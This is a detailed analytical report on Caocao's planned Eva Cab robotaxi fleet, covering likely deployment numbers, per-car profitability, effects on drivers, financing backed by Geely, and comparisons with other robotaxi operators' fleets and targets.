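A reasonable estimate for Abu Dhabi is 50 to 150 Eva Cabs by the end of 2027, if Geely starts production by the summer and the local tests go well. WeRide had about 100 vehicles in Abu Dhabi when it began driverless rides with Uber, after four years in the emirate. If production starts in the autumn, or the regulator wants a summer of testing in the final vehicle, the number could easily be below ten. A pilot in Ras Al Khaimah might add a dozen.

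Caocao could also import several hundred cars before it has permission to use them. The government-owned K2 might like the publicity, and Caocao uses "deploy" loosely enough that it could count cars waiting in a depot. But importing them early would be expensive, and the cars would earn nothing.

Ten Eva Cabs in Hong Kong would be a good result for Caocao, since Baidu's first licence there covered ten cars, but Caocao will more likely have none. Baidu may get permission for a much larger fleet in 2027, but the department would base that decision on a track record that Caocao doesn't have.

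Even at the top of these ranges, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong together would take fewer than 200 cars, so Caocao would have to deploy more than 1,800 in the five mainland cities to reach even 2,000.

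## Would an Eva Cab earn more than it costs?

An Eva Cab could probably cover its running costs in a mainland Chinese city, but not under the current staffing rules there. In the worked example below, a car that does 20 rides a day has about 24,000 yuan a year left after costs if one remote worker looks after ten cars. At Shanghai's limit of three cars per worker, the same car loses about 30,000 yuan a year. Caocao has published neither a price for the car nor a forecast of its earnings, so several of the costs are guesses.

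### What Caocao keeps from a ride today

In the first half of 2025, Caocao handled 379.5 million rides with an average value of 28.9 yuan before discounts, according to CaoCao's *Interim Report 2025* (2025). Caocao's revenue from those rides was 78.5 per cent of that value, or about 22.7 yuan a ride. Discounts to passengers probably account for most of the difference, and taxes for some of the rest.

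CaoCao does not report its number of rides for the first half of 2026, but a note to its accounts breaks down its costs. The table converts the main items into yuan per 100 yuan of bookings.

| First half of 2026 | Yuan per 100 yuan of bookings |
|---|---|
| Revenue from rides | 78.7 |
| Drivers' earnings and incentives | 63.8 |
| Commissions to aggregation platforms | 6.7 |
| Insurance, battery fees and maintenance | 3.0 |
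| Depreciation, mostly of vehicles | 2.5 |
| Commissions to local car partners | 1.4 |
| Left for staff, interest and everything else | 1.3 |

Drivers receive by far the largest share, but replacing them would save much less than 63.8 yuan. Caocao has 758,000 active drivers a month and owns only about 42,000 cars, so most drivers bring their own car or get one from a partner, and they pay for it out of their earnings. An electric car typically costs a Chinese ride-hailing driver about half of their gross income. A company that replaces the driver has to take on that cost, which leaves a saving of perhaps 30 yuan in every 100.

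Caocao would also still owe commission on Eva Cab rides booked through aggregation platforms, to which it paid 829 million yuan. Before its listing, Caocao paid these apps 7.2 to 7.5 per cent of the value of the bookings they brought in. If the rate is still the same, about nine-tenths of its bookings come through them. Caocao could save the commission by offering Eva Cabs only in its own app, but it would then have to fill the cars from the remaining tenth of bookings.

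### What a driverless car adds

Some of the new costs are for work that drivers do unpaid. A driver wipes up a spilled drink, notices a worn tyre and finds a free place to park. An operator of driverless cars has to pay people or build machines to do this. It also needs remote staff and people who can fetch a broken-down car.

Idle time would cost Caocao more with robotaxis than with human drivers. Caocao pays drivers largely by the ride, so a driver who waits an hour for a passenger bears most of the loss. An idle Eva Cab still loses value, and the remote worker watching it still earns a wage. Robotaxis therefore suit demand that lasts all day, while human drivers remain cheaper for a short rush hour.

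Insurance could cost more or less for an Eva Cab than for Caocao's current cars, which average about 7,800 yuan a year for each car it owns. Pony.ai reported in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its third-quarter results, that the premium for its newest robotaxis fell by 19 per cent at renewal, to about 40 per cent of the premium for a taxi with a driver. But Pony.ai's insurers had years of driverless operation to look at, and Caocao can't expect the same terms for a new car with no record.

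The largest unknown is the vehicle's price. Gong told Reuters that it would cost less than private cars, but that hardly narrows the range, since private cars in China sell for anything from under 50,000 yuan to over a million. According to CaoCao (2026), he also told CNBC that Geely's supply chain, factories and after-sales network give Caocao a significant cost advantage. That is plausible, but he gave no figure.

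The Eva Cab will almost certainly cost more than Caocao's ordinary ride-hailing cars, because of its sensors, computers and backup systems. Caocao sold 7,993 of those ordinary cars in the first half of 2025 for an average of 93,000 yuan each. Pony.ai's target of under 230,000 yuan for its 2027 robotaxi is a closer guide, so the worked example below uses that figure.

Caocao can also cite the savings from its human-driven custom taxis. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan found that they cost 36.4 per cent less to own and run than typical electric ride-hailing cars, according to CaoCao (2026), which commissioned the research. The saving is about 1,800 yuan a month, of which roughly 1,060 comes from a lower purchase cost spread over a long life, 725 from cheaper servicing and insurance, and only 6 from electricity.

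This is decent evidence that Caocao and Geely can make a plain, durable car and maintain it cheaply. It is weaker evidence about the Eva Cab, because the comparison covers none of the things that make a robotaxi expensive. Part of the saving may also come from Geely selling cars to its affiliate at a low price, which would reduce Caocao's costs but gain the group as a whole nothing.

### One car for one year

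The example assumes an Eva Cab in a large mainland city, working for passengers who pay what Caocao's customers pay now.

| Item | Yuan a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 191,000 | 20 rides a day for 330 days at 28.9 yuan |
| Discounts and taxes | −41,000 | 21.5 per cent of bookings, as in early 2025 |
| App commissions | −13,000 | 6.7 per cent of bookings, as in early 2026 |
| Depreciation | −46,000 | Price of 230,000 yuan, five years of use, no resale value |
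| Remote assistance | −23,000 | 14 hours a day at 50 yuan an hour, shared by ten cars |
| Electricity and battery swaps | −15,000 | 250 km a day at 0.18 yuan per km |
| Cleaning, parking and rescue | −13,000 | 40 yuan a day |
| Insurance | −8,000 | About what Caocao now pays per car |
| Servicing and repairs | −8,000 | About 2.5 times what Caocao now pays per car |
| **Surplus** | **24,000** | |

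The surplus is small, about 3.60 yuan a ride, but Caocao keeps only about 2,500 yuan, on a similar basis, from human-driven rides with the same total value. A robotaxi could therefore be about ten times as profitable for Caocao as its current business, mainly because that business earns so little.

Five years is a cautious estimate of the car's life, and it would have covered about 410,000 kilometres by then. If it lasted seven years, the surplus would rise by 13,000 yuan. But a car without a steering wheel has few second-hand buyers, and its computers may be out of date long before the rest of it wears out.

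The table leaves out several costs that Caocao can't avoid, including interest, engineers and new depots, and it assumes that the car starts earning on the day it arrives. It also includes nothing for the driving software. Afari, which makes the software, will presumably charge a fee, but Caocao has not disclosed one. If Afari charged 10 per cent of revenue, it would take 15,000 of the 24,000 yuan.

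### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed. When it changes rides per day, it also adjusts the costs that rise with each ride.

| Assumption | Worse case | Surplus | Better case | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle price (230,000 yuan) | 330,000 | 4,000 | 150,000 | 40,000 |
| Rides a day (20) | 15 | −5,000 | 25 | 52,000 |
| Price passengers pay | 20% lower | −6,000 | 20% higher | 54,000 |
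| Cars per remote worker (10) | 3 | −30,000 | 30 | 39,000 |

Whether the first Eva Cabs make money depends mostly on how many cars each remote worker supervises. A car breaks even at about five cars per worker, but Hangzhou has companies start with one. At that ratio, remote staff would cost 231,000 yuan a year per car, and the car would bring in only 150,000 yuan. Remote staff would also cost more than the 122,000 yuan Caocao pays drivers for the same bookings, because they earn an hourly wage whether or not the car has a passenger. A safety operator in the car would cost about as much as the remote staff. Caocao can therefore expect to lose money on every Eva Cab until regulators let each remote worker supervise several at once.

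However, the savings from sharing staff among more cars shrink quickly. Going from three cars per worker to ten saves 54,000 yuan per car, while going from ten to thirty saves only 15,000. After that, profit depends mostly on how busy the cars are and what passengers pay.

Twenty rides a day is realistic for an established service. *Robotaxi revenue surges fivefold* (Lee, 2026) reports that WeRide's robotaxis in China averaged more than 21 a day in the second quarter of 2026. But Pony.ai's cars averaged only about 15 in mid-2025, according to S&P Global's *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis*, and the company had already been charging fares for years. Caocao has an advantage because it already receives over two million ride requests a day and can send suitable ones to a robotaxi. However, many requests will start or end outside the permitted area, and some passengers will refuse a car with no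 driver.

Fares are just as important and harder for Caocao to control. A fare cut of about 16 per cent would eliminate the surplus. Caocao might need to cut fares that much to persuade people to try the cars. If several robotaxi companies have spare vehicles in the same district, they will probably compete on price, and passengers would then receive much of the saving on drivers' pay.

The vehicle price, which Gong emphasised, affects the surplus less than any of these. The car would still break even if it cost about 350,000 yuan. Even a price of 150,000 yuan would add less to the surplus than three more rides a day.

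An Eva Cab could be more profitable outside mainland China. Pony.ai says it is focusing its overseas expansion on places with higher fares, and Caocao could do the same in Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. The car and its electricity cost roughly the same everywhere, so most of the increase in fares would be profit, although local wages and rents would offset some of it.

### Why turnaround time matters

Caocao's automated hub in Hangzhou combines battery swapping, cleaning and dispatch software, so a robotaxi can be prepared for its next passenger in one stop. Caocao plans to open more hubs as the fleet grows. It has not disclosed how many cars one hub can handle or what a hub costs.

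A cab can't carry passengers while it is being charged or cleaned. CaoCao claims that battery swapping keeps a human-driven car on the road for 90 minutes longer each day and raises its revenue by about 1,200 yuan a month. Before its listing, it claimed one hour and about 700 yuan. The newer figure is consistent with the worked example, in which a cab completes about two rides in 90 minutes. Those two daily rides contribute about 12,000 yuan a year after their own costs, or half of the surplus.

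But a driverless car may gain less from fast swapping than a driver does. A driver who works ten hours wants to spend all of them carrying passengers, while a robotaxi can charge at four in the morning, when it would otherwise be parked. Swapping helps most if the cars are so busy that they need a second battery during the day.

The distance to the hub also matters more than the 60-second swap. A car that drives 15 minutes each way loses half an hour a day, which costs about 4,000 yuan a year. Caocao therefore needs many small hubs near its customers, where land is expensive. The existing swap stations can help, and the busiest has done 600 swaps in a day, but most were built for cars that their drivers clean.

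### Pony.ai's profit per car

Pony.ai's results are a check on these assumptions. In November 2025 it announced that its newest robotaxis had broken even across Guangzhou two weeks after they began commercial service, with 23 orders a day per car (*Pony.ai Gen-7 Robotaxi Achieves Major Profitability Milestone, Targets Tripling Fleet Next Year*). Shenzhen followed in February 2026. Each car there brought in 338 yuan a day after discounts, also from 23 orders (*Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*).

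That is less than 15 yuan an order, about a third below what Caocao collects now. If an Eva Cab earned 338 yuan a day for 330 days, it would take in about 112,000 yuan, compared with costs of about 113,000 in the worked example, excluding app commissions. It would nearly break even, as Pony.ai's cars did, so the assumed costs are at least roughly right.

Both of Pony.ai's announcements cover short periods. Two weeks is too little time to learn what repairs will cost, and February 2026 included the Spring Festival, when many human drivers go home and passengers have fewer alternatives. But the Shenzhen result seems to have held up, since daily revenue and orders per car there reached new highs in March, according to Caixin Global's *Pony AI Achieves Per Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026).

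A car breaks even in this sense when its daily revenue covers its direct operating costs. These include electricity and the depreciation of the car and its driving equipment, as Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's 7th-Generation Robotaxi Achieves Profitability in Shenzhen* explains. The measure leaves out the costs of head-office research, starting up in new cities and expanding abroad, according to 潮涌AI's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026).

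Those omitted costs are why Pony.ai still loses money. In the third quarter of 2026, it made a gross profit of 7.9 million dollars and had operating expenses of 76.6 million, including 60 million for research, according to 凤凰网财经's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026). Its operating loss of 68.7 million dollars is a better guide to its taxi business than its net loss of 136 million, which includes a 77 million fall in the value of securities it holds.

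Pony.ai's finance chief, Wang Haojun, expects positive cash flow only when the company has 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis in large Chinese cities, Lee reports. A fleet that size would spread out the company's operating loss, which is about 1.8 billion yuan a year at the third-quarter rate. Divided among 45,000 cars, the loss is roughly 41,000 yuan each, so each car would have to earn about 112 yuan a day more than its direct costs to cover it. The Eva Cab in the worked example earns 73 yuan more than its direct costs on each day it works.

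Caocao would need a smaller surplus per car to cover its own overheads, because it doesn't develop the driving system. But Geely or one of its affiliates still has to pay for that work. Afari can spread the expense over the private cars that use related software, which is an advantage over Pony.ai. If Afari charges Caocao little, the Eva Cab will look more profitable in Caocao's accounts than it is for all the companies that build and run it combined.

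### What happens to the drivers?

Caocao paid its drivers 7.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, an average of about 1,750 yuan a month for each active driver. Few people could live on that in a Chinese city, so most must drive for Caocao part-time or use several apps. The average fell from about 2,090 yuan a year earlier because the number of drivers grew by 37 per cent while their total pay grew by only 14 per cent. This happened before robotaxis took any noticeable number of rides.

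The cars promised for 2027 would have little effect on drivers nationally. Three thousand Eva Cabs, each giving 20 rides a day, would do work for which Caocao now pays drivers about 365 million yuan a year, or 2.3 per cent of their total pay. The effect could be much larger for drivers in Hangzhou or Suzhou, because the cars would be concentrated in a few districts.

With 100,000 cars, the same calculation gives a loss of 12.2 billion yuan, about three-quarters of what drivers earn from Caocao today. Drivers would lose less if the ride-hailing market grows or many of the cars go abroad. The fleet would also create some jobs. At ten cars per remote worker, it would need about 23,000 people to staff the control centres in shifts, plus cleaners and rescue crews. But these jobs would have fixed shifts, and many people drive for Caocao because they can choose their hours.

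Caocao takes part in a government pilot scheme that insures its drivers against injuries at work, and its care fund had helped 294 drivers' families by the end of June 2026. Drivers can consult an AI doctor for free, and since April the company has opened 35 rest stops for them. This support helps people who are still driving, but Caocao has not announced any plans to retrain or compensate drivers who lose work to robotaxis, or to give them priority for control-centre jobs.

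Caocao's plan for mixed fleets would at least make the change gradual. The robotaxis would probably get the steady daytime trips on familiar roads, while human drivers would get the rush hours, bad weather and distant suburbs. Caocao's software assigns each request, and the company would earn more by giving it to a car it has already paid for than to a driver. It has not said how it would divide the rides.

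## Who would pay for 100,000 robotaxis?

Geely would probably have to bear most of the cost, either by owning the cars or by guaranteeing the loans to buy them. Caocao could borrow enough for the first few thousand Eva Cabs, but 100,000 would cost three to six times the book value of all its assets. Neither company has said who will pay.

### What the fleet would cost

Since the Eva Cab has no public price, the table uses a range. The middle figure is Pony.ai's cost target for its 2027 robotaxi.

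| Price per car | 3,000 cars | 100,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 yuan | 450 million | 15 billion |
| 230,000 yuan | 690 million | 23 billion |
| 300,000 yuan | 900 million | 30 billion |

Caocao would need most of this money after 2027. At the middle price, going from 3,000 cars to 100,000 in three years would cost about 7.4 billion yuan a year. If each car lasted five years, the operator would then have to replace 20,000 a year, which would cost another 4.6 billion yuan annually. The table also leaves out depots, battery-swap stations and the 100,000 delivery vans Caocao added to its 2030 plan in June.

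### How to read Caocao's accounts

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and owes (its liabilities) on a particular day. These are the main figures for 30 June 2026 from CaoCao's interim results.

| | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Cash | 1.56 |
| Cars, property and equipment, including leased items | 1.79 |
| Other assets | 1.87 |
| **Total assets** | **5.22** |
| Borrowings | 7.36 |
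| Other liabilities | 2.02 |
| **Total liabilities** | **9.38** |
| **Deficit** | **4.16** |

If Caocao had sold all its assets for the amounts in the table and used the money to pay its creditors, it would still have owed 4.16 billion yuan. This deficit comes from years of losses. It was about 7.2 billion yuan at the end of 2024 and shrank mainly because of the stock-market listing in June 2025. In the listing, Caocao sold new shares, and some earlier investors' preferred shares, which had counted as debt, became ordinary shares.

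Caocao has ended every year since at least 2021 with a deficit, which a company can sustain for years as long as it pays its bills on time. Its short-term debts are a more urgent problem. At the end of June, it had to pay 6.90 billion yuan within a year, including 4.94 billion of borrowings, but it had only 3.11 billion in cash and other assets that it expected to use or turn into cash in that time.

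Accountants normally assume that a company is a "going concern", meaning that it will stay in business for the foreseeable future. Directors have to disclose serious doubts about this. Caocao's directors wrote that its deficit, short-term debts and losses "may cast significant doubt" on its ability to continue. They still judged its funding sufficient for the next twelve months, for these main reasons:

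- Caocao had permission to sell more asset-backed securities (ABSs), which are debts that it repays from the income of particular assets.
- A related party had confirmed that it intended to provide financial support when needed. The accounts don't name it, but it is probably Geely Holding or another company that Li Shufu controls.
- Caocao would try to renew its bank loans, increase its income from rides and control its spending, including cash payments for its own vehicles.

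This is a serious warning, but it doesn't mean Caocao is about to collapse. Its cash and unused bank credit came to about 7.2 billion yuan. That would have covered all the borrowings due within a year and left 2.2 billion, more than twice the highest estimate of what 3,000 Eva Cabs would cost. However, banks can often withdraw unused credit when a borrower gets into trouble.

The directors' forecast runs to at least June 2027, so it gives little information about how Caocao would pay for cars delivered in the second half of that year. The directors also plan to control spending on vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with buying thousands of robotaxis.

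### Could Caocao pay from its own income?

Caocao's business produces far too little cash to buy a large fleet. The company made an adjusted profit, which excludes items such as shares granted to staff, in the fourth quarter of 2025. But in the next half-year it made an adjusted loss of 307 million yuan, only 15 million less than in the same period a year earlier.

Cash flow is a better guide than losses, which include depreciation on cars that Caocao has already paid for. Its operations produced 378 million yuan in cash in 2025, according to its annual report. After finance costs of 278 million, mostly interest, about 100 million was left, enough for roughly 430 Eva Cabs at 230,000 yuan each.

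In the first half of 2026, Caocao's operations generated only 66 million yuan in cash, less than the 122 million it paid in interest. The company attributes the fall to the timing of receipts and payments, which is plausible because this figure can swing widely from one half-year to the next. But its income for the half-year also included 136 million yuan in local government subsidies, without which its results would have been much worse.

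### How Caocao finances its present cars

Caocao owns more than 42,000 cars made for ride-hailing, and it borrows against the fees they earn. The arrangement works roughly like this:

1. Caocao buys the cars, mostly from companies linked to Geely, and drivers use them to carry passengers.
2. It selects some of the cars and pledges the right to receive their future ride fees.
3. The Shanghai Stock Exchange or a trading platform for insurance-industry assets approves a maximum amount of ABSs. Caocao then sells them to investors in batches.
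4. Investors pay at once, and Caocao repays them with interest every quarter over two or three years.
5. If Caocao can't pay, investors can claim the money from Geely Holding, which guarantees the debt.

Caocao sells new asset-backed securities as old ones fall due. In the first half of 2026 it raised 2.69 billion yuan this way and repaid 2.17 billion, so about four-fifths of the new money only replaced old debt.

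By the end of June, Caocao owed 5.29 billion yuan on its asset-backed securities, but the cars pledged for them had a book value of 1.03 billion. It owed about 126,000 yuan for every car it owned, more than the average of about 92,000 yuan it received for each new car it sold in 2025. Some of the money must therefore have covered losses or repaid older debts. Investors probably rely much more on Geely's guarantee than on the cars.

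Geely Holding also guarantees nearly half of Caocao's other borrowings. In total, it backs about 6.3 billion yuan, or 85 per cent, of Caocao's borrowings. The ABSs pay only 1.87 to 3.17 per cent interest, which is very low for a company with a deficit. Banks have also lent Caocao 930 million yuan without a guarantee at 2.7 to 3.2 per cent, perhaps because they expect Geely to rescue Caocao anyway.

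### Would the same loans work for robotaxis?

Caocao could use ABSs for Eva Cabs, but the cars would probably earn too little to repay them on the present schedule. If Caocao borrowed the full 230,000 yuan for each car at 3 per cent interest and repaid it in equal quarterly payments over three years, it would pay about 80,000 yuan a year per car. In the earlier worked example, where one remote worker looks after ten cars, an Eva Cab brings in about 70,000 yuan a year before depreciation. Caocao would have to find another 10,000 yuan per car elsewhere each year until it had repaid the loan.

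The shortfall would be a manageable 30 million yuan or so a year for 3,000 cars, but about 1 billion for 100,000. If each remote worker could supervise only three cars, it would rise to about 64,000 yuan per car, or more than 190 million a year for the first 3,000.

A five-year loan would solve the problem in the first case, because the payments would fall to about 50,000 yuan a year. But investors would take a bigger risk, because the new vehicle might be out of date before they got their money back. They would also want to see how much robotaxis earn, and Caocao has no commercial record to show them. They might lend anyway if Geely guaranteed the loan, but Geely would then bear most of the risk.

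### Is there a budget for 2027?

Caocao's accounts contain no sign of an order for thousands of robotaxis. It spent 154 million yuan on vehicles, equipment and other fixed assets in the first half of 2026, down from 234 million a year earlier. At the end of June it had committed to 55 million yuan of future purchases, which the accounts don't itemize. That would buy 184 to 368 Eva Cabs in the price range above.

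This is weak evidence against the 2027 target. Geely did not complete the first engineering prototype until October, so a large order in June would have been early. Caocao can also buy from its sister companies at short notice. Caocao also said in its interim results that it had "no specific plan for material investments or acquisition of capital assets", but its annual report contains almost the same sentence, so this is probably standard wording.

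In February 2026, Caocao sold 12 million new shares and assigned HK$259.3 million of the proceeds to its robotaxi business in China and abroad. It had spent HK$41.7 million of that by the end of June. The remaining HK$217.6 million, about 190 million yuan, would buy roughly 800 Eva Cabs at the middle price if Caocao spent it on nothing else. The company expects to take until the end of 2028 to spend it all, so this money can't be the main source of funds for the 2027 fleet.

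In May, Caocao also approved a plan to buy back up to HK$200 million of its own shares using its "available internal resources", according to CaoCao (2026). That is nearly as much as it had left in the robotaxi fund. A company that expected to run short of money for cars next year would be unlikely to start a buyback, so management may expect somebody else to pay for the cars.

The limits on Caocao's purchases from Geely might also indicate a budget. Li controls both companies, so Hong Kong's Listing Rules require a yearly limit, and shareholders without an interest in the deal must approve large deals. The annual report gives limits of 3.75 billion yuan for 2025, 5.06 billion for 2026 and 6.87 billion for 2027. These cover robotaxis as well as ordinary cars for Caocao's own fleet and for resale, but the report doesn't give separate figures for each.

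These limits leave plenty of room for the 2027 target. In 2025 Caocao bought 1.49 billion yuan of vehicles under the agreements, about 40 per cent of the maximum. Even if it bought twice as many ordinary vehicles in 2027 as in 2025, it would have 3.9 billion yuan left, enough for almost 17,000 Eva Cabs at the middle price. But the limits don't commit Caocao to buying any vehicles, and it signed the agreements in April and May 2025, nearly a year before Gong promised thousands of robotaxis.

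The limits may also be out of date. FinancialReports' *CaoCao Inc* lists "New Vehicle Procurement Framework Agreements" filed on 18 May 2026, ahead of a shareholder meeting on 8 June. New agreements may not mean more robotaxis, because Caocao also began selling other Geely models in the first half of 2026, including Zeekr cars. Still, a large increase in the 2027 limit would be better evidence of a budget than anything in the annual report.

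### Who might own the cars?

The simplest solution would be for a Geely company to keep ownership of the cars and let Caocao run them, so Caocao would not need to raise 23 billion yuan. If Caocao promised a fixed rent for several years, accounting rules would generally make it record the future payments as debt. It would record little or no debt if it instead paid Geely a share of each fare, but Geely would then lose money whenever the cars stood idle.

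This would fit the annual report, which names Geely Group, not Caocao, as the company expected to deploy robotaxis by 2030. But Vimal reports that Caocao is to own the European fleet itself under the agreement with May Mobility.

Outside partners could also buy the cars. Caocao already sells ordinary cars to local fleet companies, and a taxi firm or investment fund might accept a modest return if Caocao did all the work. In Abu Dhabi, K2 could afford a first batch, though it is unclear whether it has agreed to pay for one. Before funding a large fleet, partners would want to know what happens if permits are late or the software fails. They might ask Caocao or Geely to guarantee a minimum income, which would shift much of the risk back to those companies.

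Demand for Caocao's ordinary cars is already weakening. Its revenue from vehicle sales fell by 60 per cent in the first half of 2026, to 295 million yuan, which it blamed on increasing competition.

One recent deal also shows how a partner's cars can end up with Caocao. In May 2026, Caocao lent about 51 million yuan to Shenyang Chixing Technology, which it described as an independent third party, to buy models that Caocao had chosen. In July, it exchanged the loan for 98 per cent of the company. Caocao may have planned this from the start, and the cars were not necessarily robotaxis. But lending partners the money to buy Eva Cabs would still leave Caocao exposed to losses if the business fails.

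Drivers are a less likely source of money. Caocao may let them buy vehicles and share in the income as automated operations grow, according to SMM's *CaoCao unveils upgraded Robotaxi strategy with global ambitions, new smart mobility hub*. This could give some drivers an income from the technology that replaces them. If each buyer took one car, about one in eight of Caocao's active drivers would have to buy one to fund all 100,000.

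But few drivers have 230,000 yuan to spare, and those who borrowed it would take a much bigger risk than they do now. A driver who owns an ordinary car can switch to another app or sell the car, but an Eva Cab's owner would depend on Caocao for its software, permits and passengers. If Caocao promised buyers a fixed return, regulators might treat the scheme as fundraising from the public.

Caocao could pay for thousands of cars by selling new shares, but not for 100,000. It had about 581 million shares in February, and in May and June it bought some back at an average of HK$24 each. At that price, the whole company was worth about 12 billion yuan, less than the cheapest version of the fleet would cost.

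CaoCao's *Proposed Granting of General Mandates to Repurchase Shares and to Issue Shares* asked shareholders in June for authority to issue new shares. Hong Kong's rules generally limit such a mandate to 20 per cent of existing shares. Selling that many at HK$24 would raise about 2.4 billion yuan, enough for roughly 10,000 Eva Cabs. But investors usually demand a discount, and in February they paid 9 per cent less than the last market price.

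### What can Geely afford, and what has it promised?

Geely is large enough to pay for the fleet if it wants to. Geely Automobile, the group's main listed carmaker, had revenue of about 240 billion yuan in 2024, so 7.4 billion a year for robotaxis would be about 3 per cent of that. The robotaxis would also cost Geely somewhat less than Caocao pays for them if the price includes Geely's profit. But carmaking has thin profit margins, and the group would have to choose between robotaxis and new models for private buyers.

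Geely has helped Caocao on this scale before. In the first half of 2025, related parties lent Caocao 1.95 billion yuan, and Caocao repaid them 2.85 billion yuan of old and new loans. Another 1.95 billion yuan would pay for nearly 8,500 Eva Cabs at the middle price. Geely also seems to be paying for most of the car's development. Developing a new car commonly costs a billion yuan or more, but according to the annual report, Caocao can pay at most 33 million yuan in 2026 to the Geely-linked research institute that is supposed to develop its new models.

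Geely can also make money from robotaxis without financing Caocao's. Its Farizon unit has agreed to deliver 2,000 upgraded GXR robotaxis to WeRide in 2026, according to RTTNews' *WeRide, Geely Farizon Partner To Deliver 2,000 Robotaxi GXRs*. If WeRide pays on delivery, Geely's income from the sale doesn't depend on how many passengers use the cars. If Caocao buys Eva Cabs with loans guaranteed by Geely, the group bears the risk of default until Caocao repays them.

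Geely's legal commitments so far cover Caocao's existing debts. The further support mentioned in the accounts is only an intention, with no stated amount. If Geely guaranteed loans for all 100,000 robotaxis at the middle price, its total guarantees for Caocao would rise from about 6 billion yuan to as much as 29 billion. Geely has publicly backed the 2030 target, but it has not announced a budget for the fleet or promised to guarantee that much debt.

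## How does the plan compare with other fleets and earlier promises?

To reach 100,000 robotaxis by the end of 2030, Caocao would have to expand its fleet faster than the largest fleets are growing now, and sustain that pace for four years. The leading Chinese companies roughly triple their fleets each year, using models already in production and software that drives without a safety operator. The Eva Cab is not yet in production, and Caocao has no driverless service. Most companies that made big robotaxi promises from a similar position missed them by years.

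### How fast would the fleet have to grow?

Caocao had 140 robotaxis in mid-2026. To reach 100,000 four and a half years later, it would have to multiply its fleet by 714. The fleet would have to grow by a factor of about 4.3 every year, doubling roughly every six months.

Its recent growth is not far off that pace. The fleet grew from 140 cars to over 250 in five months, a rate that would roughly quadruple it in a year. But that took only about 110 extra cars, and the same percentage growth gets much harder as the fleet gets bigger. The table assumes 3,000 cars at the end of 2027 and a constant growth rate after that.

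| End of year | Robotaxis | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3,000 | about 2,700 |
| 2028 | 9,700 | 6,700 |
| 2029 | 31,000 | 21,000 |
| 2030 | 100,000 | 69,000 |

The fleet would grow about elevenfold in 2027 and then 3.2-fold each year. In 2030, Caocao would have to add 190 cars a day and find permits, parking and passengers for them. If it instead added the same number of cars every year from 2028, the fleet would have to grow almost twelvefold in 2028, when Gong expects large-scale delivery to only start.

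The fewer cars Caocao deploys in 2027, the faster its fleet would have to grow later. If it had 1,000 cars at the end of 2027, the fleet would have to grow 4.6-fold in each of the next three years.

### How large are the other fleets?

Waymo has the largest fleet whose size is known. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, up from 1,975 in June. WeRide had more than 2,300 at the end of October, according to *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (凤凰网, 2026). WeRide also advertises a Level 4 fleet of about 4,100, but that includes other vehicles, such as buses and street sweepers.

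Baidu's latest results don't give Apollo Go's fleet size, but its mileage and ride counts allow rough estimates. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that the cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, which would take about 1,850 cars at 200 kilometres a day each. Apollo Go also completed 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter, according to Lee, which would take about 1,800 cars at 20 rides a day each. Neither estimate includes idle cars, and most of the Wuhan fleet was still parked in July, so the full fleet is probably larger.

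On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 driverless cars registered in Texas, though not necessarily all in service. Of these, 773 were Cybercabs and the rest Model Ys, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Nine days later, the number of registered Cybercabs had reached 1,107, but riders had spotted only 518 of them on the road, as Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*.

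| Company | Robotaxis, autumn 2026 | Years since first public driverless service | Share without a safety operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | 6 | Nearly all public rides |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 3 | Unpublished, but all three current models run driverless |
| WeRide | over 2,300 | about 1 | Unpublished |
| Apollo Go | perhaps 2,000 | 4 | Unpublished |
| Tesla | about 1,840 registered in Texas | under 1 | Unpublished for the whole fleet |
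| Caocao | over 250 | no service yet | Unpublished, with driverless tests in one district |

The gaps in the last column make the Chinese fleets hard to compare. A company with 2,000 cars and an operator in each has not shown that it can run a driverless service.

Pony.ai is the most useful comparison for growth. It had about 1,160 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and aims to triple its fleet to 3,500 by the end of 2026. *Losses, losses, and more losses* (Lau, 2026) reports that WeRide, which had 1,300 cars at the end of April, is growing at a similar rate. If Pony.ai kept tripling its fleet every year, it would reach 100,000 cars in about January 2030. Caocao promises to reach 100,000 by the end of 2030, starting with one-fourteenth as many cars as Pony.ai's target for the end of 2026. Nobody has yet shown that a fleet can keep tripling once it has passed 4,000 cars.

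### What are the others planning?

Waymo's 2027 target is as steep as Caocao's long-term path. DiMauro reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of that year, using part of the $5 billion it recently borrowed. Growing from 4,000 to 20,000 cars in 14 months is equivalent to quadrupling every year. The loan is about 33 billion yuan, which is more than the cost of 100,000 Eva Cabs at 300,000 yuan each.

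Waymo may well miss that target too. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. That would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, when it has roughly doubled each year since spring 2025. More cars also don't automatically bring more passengers. Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but its cars were empty for nearly half the miles they drove, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

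Xpeng's plan is vaguer than Caocao's. The day before Gong's interview, Xpeng's president, Brian Gu, told Reuters that the company would probably produce "hundreds to thousands" of robotaxis over the next 12 to 18 months. Gu also said that Xpeng still needed partners to operate them. Caocao, by contrast, has an operating business but has not finished its car.

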